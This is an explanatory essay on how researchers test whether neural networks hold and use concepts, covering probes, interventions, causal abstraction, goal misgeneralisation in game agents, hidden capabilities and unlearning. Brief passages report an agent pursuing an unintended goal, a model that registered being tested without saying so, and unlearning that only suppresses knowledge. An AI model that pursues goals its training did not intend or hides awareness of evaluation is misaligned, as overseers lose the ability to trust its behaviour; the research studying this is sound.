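Some of the probe's success may come from what the probe learned in training rather than from the agent's internal state. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard check called a *control task*, which gives each type of input a random label and trains a second probe on those labels. *Selectivity* is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. At the depot, the judge would toss a coin to label each of the 16 kinds. A probe consisting of a 16-line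 table would score 100% on both tasks, so its selectivity would be zero. A linear probe, which adds up weighted activations and compares the total with a threshold, can reproduce far fewer labellings. If the activations are just the scanner's four readings, it can reproduce only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible labellings, about 3%.

High selectivity doesn't show that the agent uses what the probe found. Suppose one layer of the network copies all four readings, but the last step uses only the sticker reading. A linear probe will read glass from that layer perfectly, although glass doesn't influence the belt.

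The judge therefore changes the internal glass reading from yes to no while the agent handles an unmarked box of tumblers, and leaves everything else alone. If the agent sorts by glass, it should send the box to the ordinary belt instead of the padded one, and changing the sticker reading should make no difference.

The judge also has to check that the intervention changes nothing else. If the agent prints customs forms for parcels going abroad, it should still print them afterward. If it stops, the intervention may have broken the network, which would also make the agent sort glass badly.

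### Fodor's conditions as tests

In 2022, Charles Lovering and Ellie Pavlick turned a procedure like this into a specification in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. They started from five conditions that the philosopher Jerry Fodor had set for concepts:

1. Concepts are particular mental items that act as causes and effects.
2. They apply to things in the world.
3. They are parts of thoughts and of one another, and a whole gets its content from its parts.
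4. People learn quite a lot of them.
5. They are public, so two people can have the same concept.

Lovering and Pavlick don't claim that Fodor's theory should be the standard for AI, and they regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for meeting it. They left out the fourth condition because hardly anyone disputes that neural networks learn.

Their specification requires a system to support four operations. *Encode* turns an image into an internal representation, and *predict* turns that representation into a name. *Has_concept* reports whether the representation contains a given concept, and *ablate* removes the concept from it. The tests then combine these operations:

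| Test | What has to happen | Fodor's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | *Predict* gives each image the name that an ideal observer would give it | 2 and 5 |
| Token of type | One detector finds the concept wherever it occurs, including in classes missing from the detector's training | 3 |
| Modular | After *ablate* removes one concept, *has_concept* no longer finds it but still finds the others | 3 |
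| Causal | After *ablate* removes a concept, *predict* can only guess about that concept but does as well as before on the rest | 1 |

The images came from 18 classes with invented names, one for each combination of layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and stroke (clean or fuzzy). A *dax*, for example, had clean ovals in a horizontal layout. The eight individual layouts, shapes and strokes were the atomic concepts.

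Lovering and Pavlick tested five networks. Three were pretrained on large collections of photographs or captioned images, and two were trained only on the new images. They used linear classifiers for *predict* and *has_concept*. For *ablate*, they used a method that finds the direction in the activations that best separates, for example, horizontal from vertical, and removes the variation along it. The method can repeat this many times, but the main results come from a single round.

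The networks named about 98% of the images correctly. In a harder version of the grounding test, 99% of the training images in each class had a colour specific to that class. In the test images, colour no longer indicated the class, but the three pretrained networks still got about 75% right, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

For the token-of-type test, a detector might learn layouts from three classes that all had clean ovals, then look for the same layouts in rectangles. These detectors were right about 75% of the time on new classes, and did better after learning from 15 classes. The networks also mostly passed the modular test, though Lovering and Pavlick admit that its pass mark of 75% is arbitrary. But removing a layout sometimes damaged the representation of shape when there were few training classes.

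All five networks failed the causal test. Ablating layout should have left *predict* unable to distinguish a dax from a *slup*, which differs from it only in layout, but it still distinguished such classes far more often than chance. More rounds of ablation made it worse at everything, including the concepts that the ablation was meant to preserve.

One explanation is that a network represents *dax* as a unit, alongside *oval* and *horizontal*, and uses that unit to name the image. Lovering and Pavlick looked for signs that the network instead builds the whole from its parts over successive layers. Classifiers could detect the parts in earlier layers than the whole. But on individual images, the classifier for the whole made different mistakes from the classifiers for the parts until the last layer. Lovering and Pavlick call this result inconclusive because both kinds of classifier may have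 been guessing.

The failure could also come from the erasure method. If the depot's network stores the glass reading in two places, erasing one copy may leave the belt unchanged even though the agent depends on glass. The method removed only information that a linear classifier could use, and the main experiments applied it only to the network's final output. The result is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concepts.

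LEACE, a better eraser from 2023, removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect the concept in one step, while disturbing the activations as little as possible. *Distributed alignment search* looks directly for the part of the activations that has the right effect on behaviour, rather than first finding a concept with a probe and then testing whether it matters. Using either method in place of *ablate* in the specification might change the result for the same networks.

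### The board inside Othello-GPT

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published a case in which an intervention did work. They trained Othello-GPT, a language model with eight layers, on 20 million random games of the board game Othello, written as lists of moves. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on where each colour's discs are. The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A copy trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still predicted illegal moves just 0.02% of the time, so memorized games can't explain the result.

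Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal state. Linear probes got about 20% of squares wrong, little better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To intervene, the team adjusted the activations until the probe read a different state for one square. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors on boards that could occur in a game and 0.06 on boards that couldn't. Without the intervention, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59. This is strong evidence that the model uses the board it represents, because the altered board predicts which moves appear in and disappear from the model's predictions.

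*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites Othello-GPT as an example of a non-linear representation, but adds that later work by Neel Nanda and colleagues suggests the representation is linear. Nanda's team used linear probes to detect "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white", with about 99% accuracy. The two players alternate, so a disc that is "mine" at one move is "theirs" at the next, and a linear probe can't easily undo that switching. The first linear probes had failed because the researchers were looking for the wrong concept. A judge who finds no trace of *contains glass* should therefore consider whether the network uses different categories for parcels.

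### An algorithm for unseen sums

Researchers can sometimes identify the whole algorithm a network uses. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 60 + 70, the answer is 130 − 113 = 17. There are 113² = 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It memorised those first and only much later began to get the others right.

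The learned method treats each number as a position on a clock with 113 hours. For a few frequencies w, each equal to 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the network does the following:

1. It represents the inputs a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these to get the position of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
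3. It gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right remainder.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers about 0.998, so a little noise could make a wrong answer score highest. The network used five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores close to the right one on one frequency usually scores much lower on another. The formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies made the network perform worse than chance, while removing the others improved its performance.

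Identifying an algorithm supports claims about inputs that nobody has tried, because the algorithm gives the right answer to every sum for the same reason. A judge could have checked all 12,769 sums here, but nobody could check every sum of two 35-digit numbers. The inference depends on having a complete description of the algorithm. The 5% of variation that the formula leaves out could include an exception for a few sums.

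Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some similar networks add by averaging the two clock positions instead of multiplying them. Since cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a + b)/2)cos(w(a − b)/2), the strength of the signal then depends on the difference between a and b. For some pairs, the signal nearly vanishes at one frequency, and the network has to rely on other frequencies. Two networks can therefore give all the same answers while one has a much narrower margin on certain sums, and only someone who looked inside would know which sums those are.

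### Concepts traced through training

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues asked whether it had also learned human chess concepts. They fitted linear probes to each layer of copies of the network taken at different points in a million steps of training. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player is in check, to judgements that chess programs already computed, such as king safety. Many became readable from the activations within roughly the first tenth of training.

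The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between successive copies of the network, which provided evidence independent of the probes for the same period. In his assessment, the network had only a crude grasp of piece values at 16,000 steps and a solid one at 32,000. By 64,000 steps it judged king safety better in unbalanced positions, and by 128,000 it was better at telling which attacks would succeed.

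The study is weaker evidence than the Othello-GPT study about what the network uses, because it read concepts without changing them. It could also find only concepts the researchers thought to look for. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, whose play on related puzzles improved.

Wang and colleagues did something similar for language models, with stricter controls. They followed 12 concepts, including parts of speech, types of name and word frequency, through 19 stages of training in two models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They measured selectivity and *Concept Energy*, which is based on the gradient, or how a very small change in the activations would affect the model's error in predicting the next token. If a concept's directions make up 1% of the space but receive 4% of the squared gradient, that is four times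 the share expected by chance, which gives a score of log₂ 4 = 2. Concept Energy is this score minus the score for the control task.

For 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, Concept Energy reached its first peak before selectivity rose most steeply. Selectivity then usually levelled off, while Concept Energy sometimes fell and sometimes peaked again. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody has independently validated the common assumption that a rising probe score shows when a model acquires a concept. Their measure can't validate it either, but it shows that predictions can become sensitive to a concept's directions before a probe gets much better at reading them.

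### A mapping that does the work itself

The interventions on Othello-GPT tested whether one variable, the board, affects the output as the rules require. *Causal abstraction* extends this test to a whole algorithm. A network counts as implementing an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables.

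Suppose a network takes four items and outputs yes if two statements, "the first two match" and "the last two match", are both true or both false, and no otherwise. One algorithm for this task stores the truth of each statement and then compares them. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, a researcher runs it on a case where both pairs match, but replaces the activations that supposedly store the truth of the first statement with those from a case where the first pair differs. The answer should change from yes to no. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Distributed alignment search trains the mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations to maximize this share.

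However, a powerful mapping can produce the right answers by itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm for the task it performs. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, some pattern of activations in that layer produces it. The mapping can then recover the input, calculate any variable the algorithm uses, and set the activations to produce the required answer.

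Experiments support this. On the matching task, linear mappings fitted the algorithm much worse in the third layer than in the first, which might suggest that the network stores the two statements early on. The difference disappeared with non-linear mappings, which reached over 80% even on a network with random weights.

The researchers also used a task in which the model has to name the recipient in a sentence where two people appear and one then gives something to the other. The algorithm stores only the order of the names. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned this task, yet non-linear mappings could still align them with the algorithm. The mappings reached 100% on untrained models of every size, including on test cases they hadn't been trained on.

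One reply is to allow only linear mappings, for which the theorem doesn't hold. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adds that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable non-linearly, although some small networks seem to have non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues have reservations about this restriction because neural networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no reason in principle why their representations should be linear, and a linear mapping would miss any that aren't.

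Sutter and colleagues also note that their proof shows only that a mapping exists. That mapping may rely on perfect knowledge of the network and may not be learnable from limited data. In one experiment, the trained mapping stayed at about 50% even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect one exists. But this is only a partial defence, since the mappings for untrained language models also worked on new cases.

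As with probes, the practical answer seems to be to state how complex the mapping is and try it on an untrained copy of the network. If the mapping fits the untrained copy equally well, the fit is no evidence that the agent has learned the algorithm. A simple mapping that fits only the trained network, as linear mappings did for the largest Pythia model, is fairly good evidence that the agent has learned it.

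### Turning a feature up too far

Researchers often intervene by strengthening a feature, which is a direction in the activations that corresponds to something recognisable. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature passed a test of sensitivity, becoming active for pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in several languages, and a test of specificity, reaching its highest values only when the bridge was present. When Anthropic's researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge.

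Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is a causal lever that the system uses. But the feature never reaches ten times its normal maximum in ordinary use, and a part that does nothing in its usual range might have a large effect at that level. Suppose a depot agent adds 1 for a sticker and 0.1 for glass, and uses the padded belt when the total exceeds 0.5. Glass never affects the choice of belt, because a sticker is enough by itself and 0.1 is too little without one. If the judge sets the glass reading to ten times its maximum, it adds 1 and every parcel goes to the padded belt, so the judge might wrongly conclude that the agent sorts by glass.

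The remedy is to use values that actually occur. Setting the glass reading to 0 or 1, or copying it from another parcel, would have shown that it doesn't affect the choice of belt. Raising a feature gradually also helps, because the judge can see whether the effect begins within the normal range. Copying values from one input to another can still produce combinations that never occur, such as a sentence whose first half mentions one person and whose second half refers back to another. Gradients avoid large changes, but they describe only the effects of very small changes to the agent's current state. In the example, the gradient for the total would include glass's contribution of 0.1, even though glass never changes the choice of belt.

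The Golden Gate result is still good evidence that the feature is connected to how the model talks about the bridge, since the model didn't produce nonsense or talk about another landmark. It is weaker evidence of how much the feature contributes to an ordinary answer.

### Concepts in language models

Probes for everyday concepts need examples that differ in the concept and little else. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) call producing such examples *delineating* a concept, and they did it for *ambition*, *investigation*, *democracy* and *envy*. They took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates and had GPT-4o imitate each one twice, once with the concept and once without. In one pair, the passage with ambition has Jake announcing that he aims to reach a million followers, while the other has Sarah saying that the followers need to see something.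 A separately prompted model then relabelled the examples. The team adjusted that model's instructions until its labels matched people's on over 90% of at least 360 hand-labelled cases, and kept only pairs whose two passages received opposite labels.

Linear probes detected the concepts in seven open models. On layer 15 of Meta's Llama-3-8B, a probe for ambition was right 91% of the time with all 4,096 parameters, 80% with 80 parameters and 74% with 20. Such accuracy with so few parameters makes it unlikely that the probe had just memorised its examples.

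The paper's other controls are weaker evidence than it suggests. The team trained probes on random labels or scrambled text and tested them on the real examples, where accuracy fell to about 50%. But any probe trained on random labels would score about 50% on real labels, however much it could memorise. The usual control task would test the probe on the same random labels it was trained to predict.

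It also isn't clear how much of the concept comes from the model. An average of the word vectors, taken before the first layer had processed them, gave 87% accuracy for ambition, so word choice alone reveals a lot. Abdelwahab and colleagues address this with 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which the concept appears only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. The probe's average output rose above its threshold in those sentences and fell again afterwards, while a running average over the whole story did not show this pattern. That supports their view that the model does more than pool words, although an average over the current sentence would have been a fairer comparison.

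Abdelwahab and colleagues present the probes as monitors that need little compute, and they leave to future work whether the concepts influence what the models write. Until someone tests this by intervening on the models' internal states, the results show only that the models carry information about ambition.

Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, don't require the judge to choose a concept in advance. The Jacobian lens is a linear method that turns a model's intermediate activations into words. Anthropic reports that when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, the readout includes "ERROR". The readouts can be noisy, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards unreliable data, filters out spurious words, and more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

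Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go further and produce whole descriptions of activations. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but didn't say so. However, the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A judge at the depot who read "fragile glass" in such a description would have good reason to test for glass, but would still need to run the test.

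### How much of the network remains unexplained

Nobody has an account of a large language model as complete as the one for the network that learned addition modulo 113. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand how networks work, but now gives priority to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but turning activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and his co-authors explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

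Some researchers still pursue the larger goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers are finding simpler circuits that describe networks more faithfully, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what the network is doing. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on the choice of thresholds. Knowing each neuron's job is also not enough to know how the neurons work together.

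How much this matters to a judge depends on the claim. A judge can show that the depot's agent uses its glass reading with a few well-controlled interventions, leaving most of the network unexplained. But the judge has to account for the rest of the network to show that nothing else will ever determine the belt, including a counter that hasn't yet reached 10,000.

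## Telling an absent concept from one that is present but not used

Suppose the depot's agent sends an unmarked box of glass tumblers to the ordinary belt. The agent may have nothing inside it that tracks glass. It may have been able to recognise the glass, but the test got in the way, for example because the harness left out the notes file that explains what the padded belt is for. Or it may register the glass reading but still choose the belt by whether the box has a sticker. The tumblers break in all three cases, so the staff can't tell from the breakage which explanation is right. They need to know, because retraining the agent won't fix a faulty test.

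### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. The team trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

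The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. If its capabilities had failed, the agent would instead have died or got stuck.

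An agent that only runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so the score has to be compared with a baseline. In a retest, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could be because the agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved in some levels. Moving it in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at going for the coin, and moving it more often helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere in it. These results show that networks of this kind can learn to pursue the coin, but they don't settle what the original agent had learned, because it was trained differently.

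Two further tests narrowed down what the original agent was following. The first looked at the agent's *critic*, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the second test, the team made the end wall passable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the agent's choices better than "go to the wall" does, and "get the coin" fits neither its choices nor the critic's estimates.

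Did the agent lack the concept of a coin, or could it tell coins from scenery and run past them anyway? Its training never required it to separate the coin from the end of the level, so it may well have lacked the concept. On the other hand, it missed the coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence on its moves. Three observations would help to decide:

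1. *A probe for the coin's position*, on levels where the coin moves. If the probe does no better on this agent than on an untrained network, that is evidence of absence.
2. *A level with no way on to the right.* If the agent then goes to the coin, it could recognise coins all along and had been following something else. If it doesn't, it may recognise coins and be indifferent to them, so this result would prove little.
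3. *Brief retraining with moved coins*, alongside a second agent that had trained with invisible coins. If the original learns to fetch coins much faster, it probably had some of the concept already.

### A maze agent that could find the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of another of Langosco's agents, which runs through mazes to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in a small area in the top right corner. When it is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

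Halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a grid of activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activations marked where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze.

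This agent had an internal state that tracked the cheese and affected its moves, even though it sometimes passed the cheese by. Whether it reached the cheese depended partly on distance. Across about 5,000 mazes, predictions based on three distances were correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would reach the cheese. Someone who had seen only the mazes where it went to the corner would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't find cheese.

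We can't safely conclude the same about the coin. The cheese's position varied a little during training, so the agent had some reason to track it, but the coin was always at the end wall.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether anyone can find goals by looking inside a network. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and a classifier did no better than chance at telling from their raw weights which task each had learned. The paper's explanation is that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. That is a good reason not to look for a goal such as *reach the end of the level* in raw weights. But Mini and colleagues had an easier problem, because they read activations while the agent faced a maze they could see, and they were looking for the cheese's position, which is simpler than a goal.

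### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

An agent's concepts can also do more than track an object. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban well even though it wasn't given a model of the game for looking ahead.

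Researchers tested for two concepts that apply to each square of the board. These are the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, if it ever does either. Linear probes predicted both far better from the agent's activations than from the board itself. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes changed when the first one wouldn't work.

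To see whether the agent used these routes, the team built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the square where that route begins. They did this on 200 levels where the agent had to choose its own path and 200 where it had to choose a path for a box.

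| Where the team intervened | Agent takes the long path | Random directions | Agent pushes the box the long way | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions were about the same size, so they show how often any disturbance of that size would have worked. Their results varied a lot between runs, which makes the 56.2% weaker evidence than the rest. Overall, this is strong evidence that the agent's choices depend on the plans that the probes decode.

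Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move. The plans they read from it improved during the wait, and it solved levels that it otherwise failed. The agent began to benefit from waiting early in training, at about the time its plans became easy to read. Without the wait, an evaluator would have mistaken some failures caused by too little time to plan for evidence that the agent lacked the concept.

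### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, having an ability, from *performance*, using it on a particular occasion. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bilingual person who generally speaks one language. Someone who has heard only that language can't tell how well the person speaks the other. The paper applies the distinction to language models that did badly on BIG-bench, a large set of tasks, and then did much better when researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning.

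Performance can fail for many reasons besides the wrong prompt. The depot's agent may sort by glass at normal speed but not when the belt runs twice as fast, or it may choose the right belt and then name it in a format that the harness can't read. But an improvement under better conditions doesn't always show that the agent already had the concept. If a prompt includes ten labelled parcels, the agent may have learned the rule from the prompt.

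An agent may use a concept only when given help. To conclude that the agent already had the concept, a judge needs a control showing that the same help does not improve the performance of an agent that lacks it.

### A concept that prompts could not reach

Park and colleagues' own experiments had a control of this kind. They trained image generators, which turn a description into a picture, on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then tested whether the generators could draw a small blue circle, a combination absent from the training images. To succeed, a generator has to change colour and size independently.

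With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never learned to produce the picture. The team then tried adding the component for "blue" to the generator's internal state and, separately, exaggerating the prompt by asking for a stronger blue than the training descriptions contained. Each method worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

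Neither method worked before that point. This control is important because it shows that the intervention wasn't drawing the small blue circle by itself and that something in the generator had to be ready first. The team also put the part of a fully trained generator that interprets prompts into earlier versions of the same generator. This began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. The last 2,000 steps therefore seem to have gone mostly into connecting the prompt to an ability the generator already had.

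A test with photographs of faces gave a more extreme result. Interventions began to make the generator produce women with hats at around 500,000 steps, but prompting for them still didn't work after 2 million. Park and colleagues suggest that such hidden capabilities may be common in generative models. Their evidence comes mostly from coloured shapes, so this is still a hypothesis for large commercial models.

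The small-circle generator learned to combine *small* and *blue* at 6,000 steps by the intervention test, but at 8,000 steps or never by the prompt test. Both results are correct because each records when the generator met a particular criterion. Language models show a similar spread. Wang and colleagues compared their gradient-based measure with probes and with behaviour, in one case using minimal pairs that tested grammar. In both behavioural comparisons, the model's predictions became sensitive to a concept's directions before its behaviour changed most. A sentence such as "The agent learned *contains glass* on 1 March" is therefore incomplete unless it names the test.

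### What comes back after unlearning

Researchers sometimes try to make a model forget something, which they call *unlearning*. A model that no longer answers questions about a subject may have lost the information or may just have stopped giving it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the model's original weights and U the unlearning process, then U has removed the answer only if

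I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

The left side is the mutual information between the new weights and the answer. When it is zero, the weights contain no information about the answer.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used a substitute. They took a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of different events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help anyone guess the year of another, so if the model could again answer questions about the remaining facts, those facts must still have been in the weights.

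Retraining restored at least 88% of the model's accuracy on facts from its original training, whichever of three unlearning methods the team had used, so most of that information had still been in the model. But for random birthdays that the team had taught the model shortly before, retraining restored less than 35% of the accuracy with two of the methods. As a control, the team gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays. It got at most 31.2% of the four-choice questions right, compared with 25% for guessing.

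Deeb and Roger warn that failing to recover the facts doesn't prove they are gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some might not uncover the others. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that fifty steps of training on other text from the same domain didn't bring back a suppressed item, but a single step on the item itself did. A probe could read the item from the model throughout. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), however, reports experiments in which concepts returned after training on unrelated material.

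The speed of relearning is useful evidence only when compared with the speed at which a model that never had the skill learns it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) makes this comparison for chess models' skill at keeping the king safe. After unlearning, training resumed without the examples that teach a model how to respond to check. Within 12 steps, the models that had once had the skill scored 0.81–0.91 on it, while the scores of models that had never learned it changed by less than 0.03. This is strong evidence that the skill had only been suppressed.

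The contrast is sometimes weaker. The same paper reports that, for subject-verb agreement in English, models that had never learned the skill needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as much text as models that were relearning it, so at the low end they learned slightly faster. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that networks usually relearned suppressed rules faster than new networks learned them, but took longer with the simplest rules because training first had to undo the suppression. Relearning also took longer when the suppression had lasted longer. Slow relearning is therefore weaker evidence that a concept is absent than fast relearning is that it is present.

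### Knowing a fact and acting on it

Language-model agents often answer a question about their situation correctly and then act in a way that doesn't fit the answer, like the models that could define a haiku but not complete one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on navigating a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The paper describes three cases in which the model correctly answered that the way ahead was blocked but walked into the wall when it had to move. The question and the move came in separate requests, so the model's answer wasn't in its input when it moved.

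Okcu and colleagues also tried to measure the gap across 3,194 decisions. They used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was, and inferred from its past moves how much it valued each position. The *belief–action gap* is the expected value of the best move, given those beliefs, minus the expected value of the move the model made. It fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned, even though the probes didn't find a clearer picture of the grid after the reasoning. They identified the model's exact position less often, 13.1% of the time compared with 34.8%.

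The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among the four possible moves would get 25%. The gap measured before reasoning therefore depends on values that explain very little of what the model did. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gives some support to the finding that reasoning helps. It tested whether models recognise that a task needs an external tool and then use one. In one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, recognising the need without using a tool was 42.58 percentage points more common than the reverse. In the version that reasons first, the difference was 1.96 points.

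In a much larger study, *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast systems, most of which pick an option without writing anything, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which reasons. For each of 19,663 situations, they asked separately what was true (for example, whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying) and what to do next. When the six most accurate systems chose a wrong action, they had answered every factual question correctly in 73–85% of cases.

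That figure overstates the failure to use knowledge, for two reasons. First, some of the "wrong" actions were as good as the official answer. In one of the three simulated worlds, these made up 96% of the errors that GPT-6.1 made with its facts right. Second, the facts may not have been enough to determine the right action. By Li and colleagues' test, they are enough only if at least one action is right in all the situations that share the same factual answers. Otherwise, a system could know all those facts and still have no way to choose correctly.

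The researchers then generated 1,200 situations that pass the test, each with an ordered list of rules to apply. A commercial system called JEV answered 97–100% of the factual questions correctly. Given only a list of the facts, it chose the right action every time. When it had to read the same facts from the full history of events, it chose correctly only 79.1% of the time. Adding JEV's own factual answers to the history raised its accuracy to 96.8%. JEV could therefore read the facts and apply the rules, but often failed to do both at once. Adding GPT-6.1's own answers barely helped it, because most of its errors here came from misreading the facts.

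In more natural situations, adding the correct facts helped most systems by only 3 to 7 points. On a set of household tasks, telling JEV the next sub-goal, such as "fetch" or "clean", raised its accuracy by 16.3 points, while giving it the relevant facts raised it by 5.3. JEV mostly lacked a grasp of what to do next on these tasks. Its failures are therefore strong evidence that it lacks the concept *what this task needs next*, but weak evidence that it lacks the concept *the cup is dirty*.

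Right actions can also mislead. When a system got at least one fact wrong, it still chose the right action 62–70% of the time. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can also fail for the opposite reason to JEV's, by acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of its surroundings. If the scanner wrongly reports no glass and the agent uses the ordinary belt, the agent has still applied the concept correctly.

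### When failure counts against possession

These results don't excuse every failure. Someone can always say that the agent has the concept and that the right prompt, intervention or reward would have brought it out, but that claim is uninformative about the agent if no result could count against it. A single failure doesn't show that the concept is absent either, since the Sokoban agent can fail when it acts too quickly, and most people sometimes fail to use concepts they have.

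A single failure is weak evidence that an agent lacks a concept. Suppose an agent that has the concept still fails 1 minimal pair in 5, while an agent that lacks it guesses and so fails 3 in 4. One failure is then 3.75 times as likely from the agent that lacks the concept, and five independent failures are about 740 times as likely from that agent.

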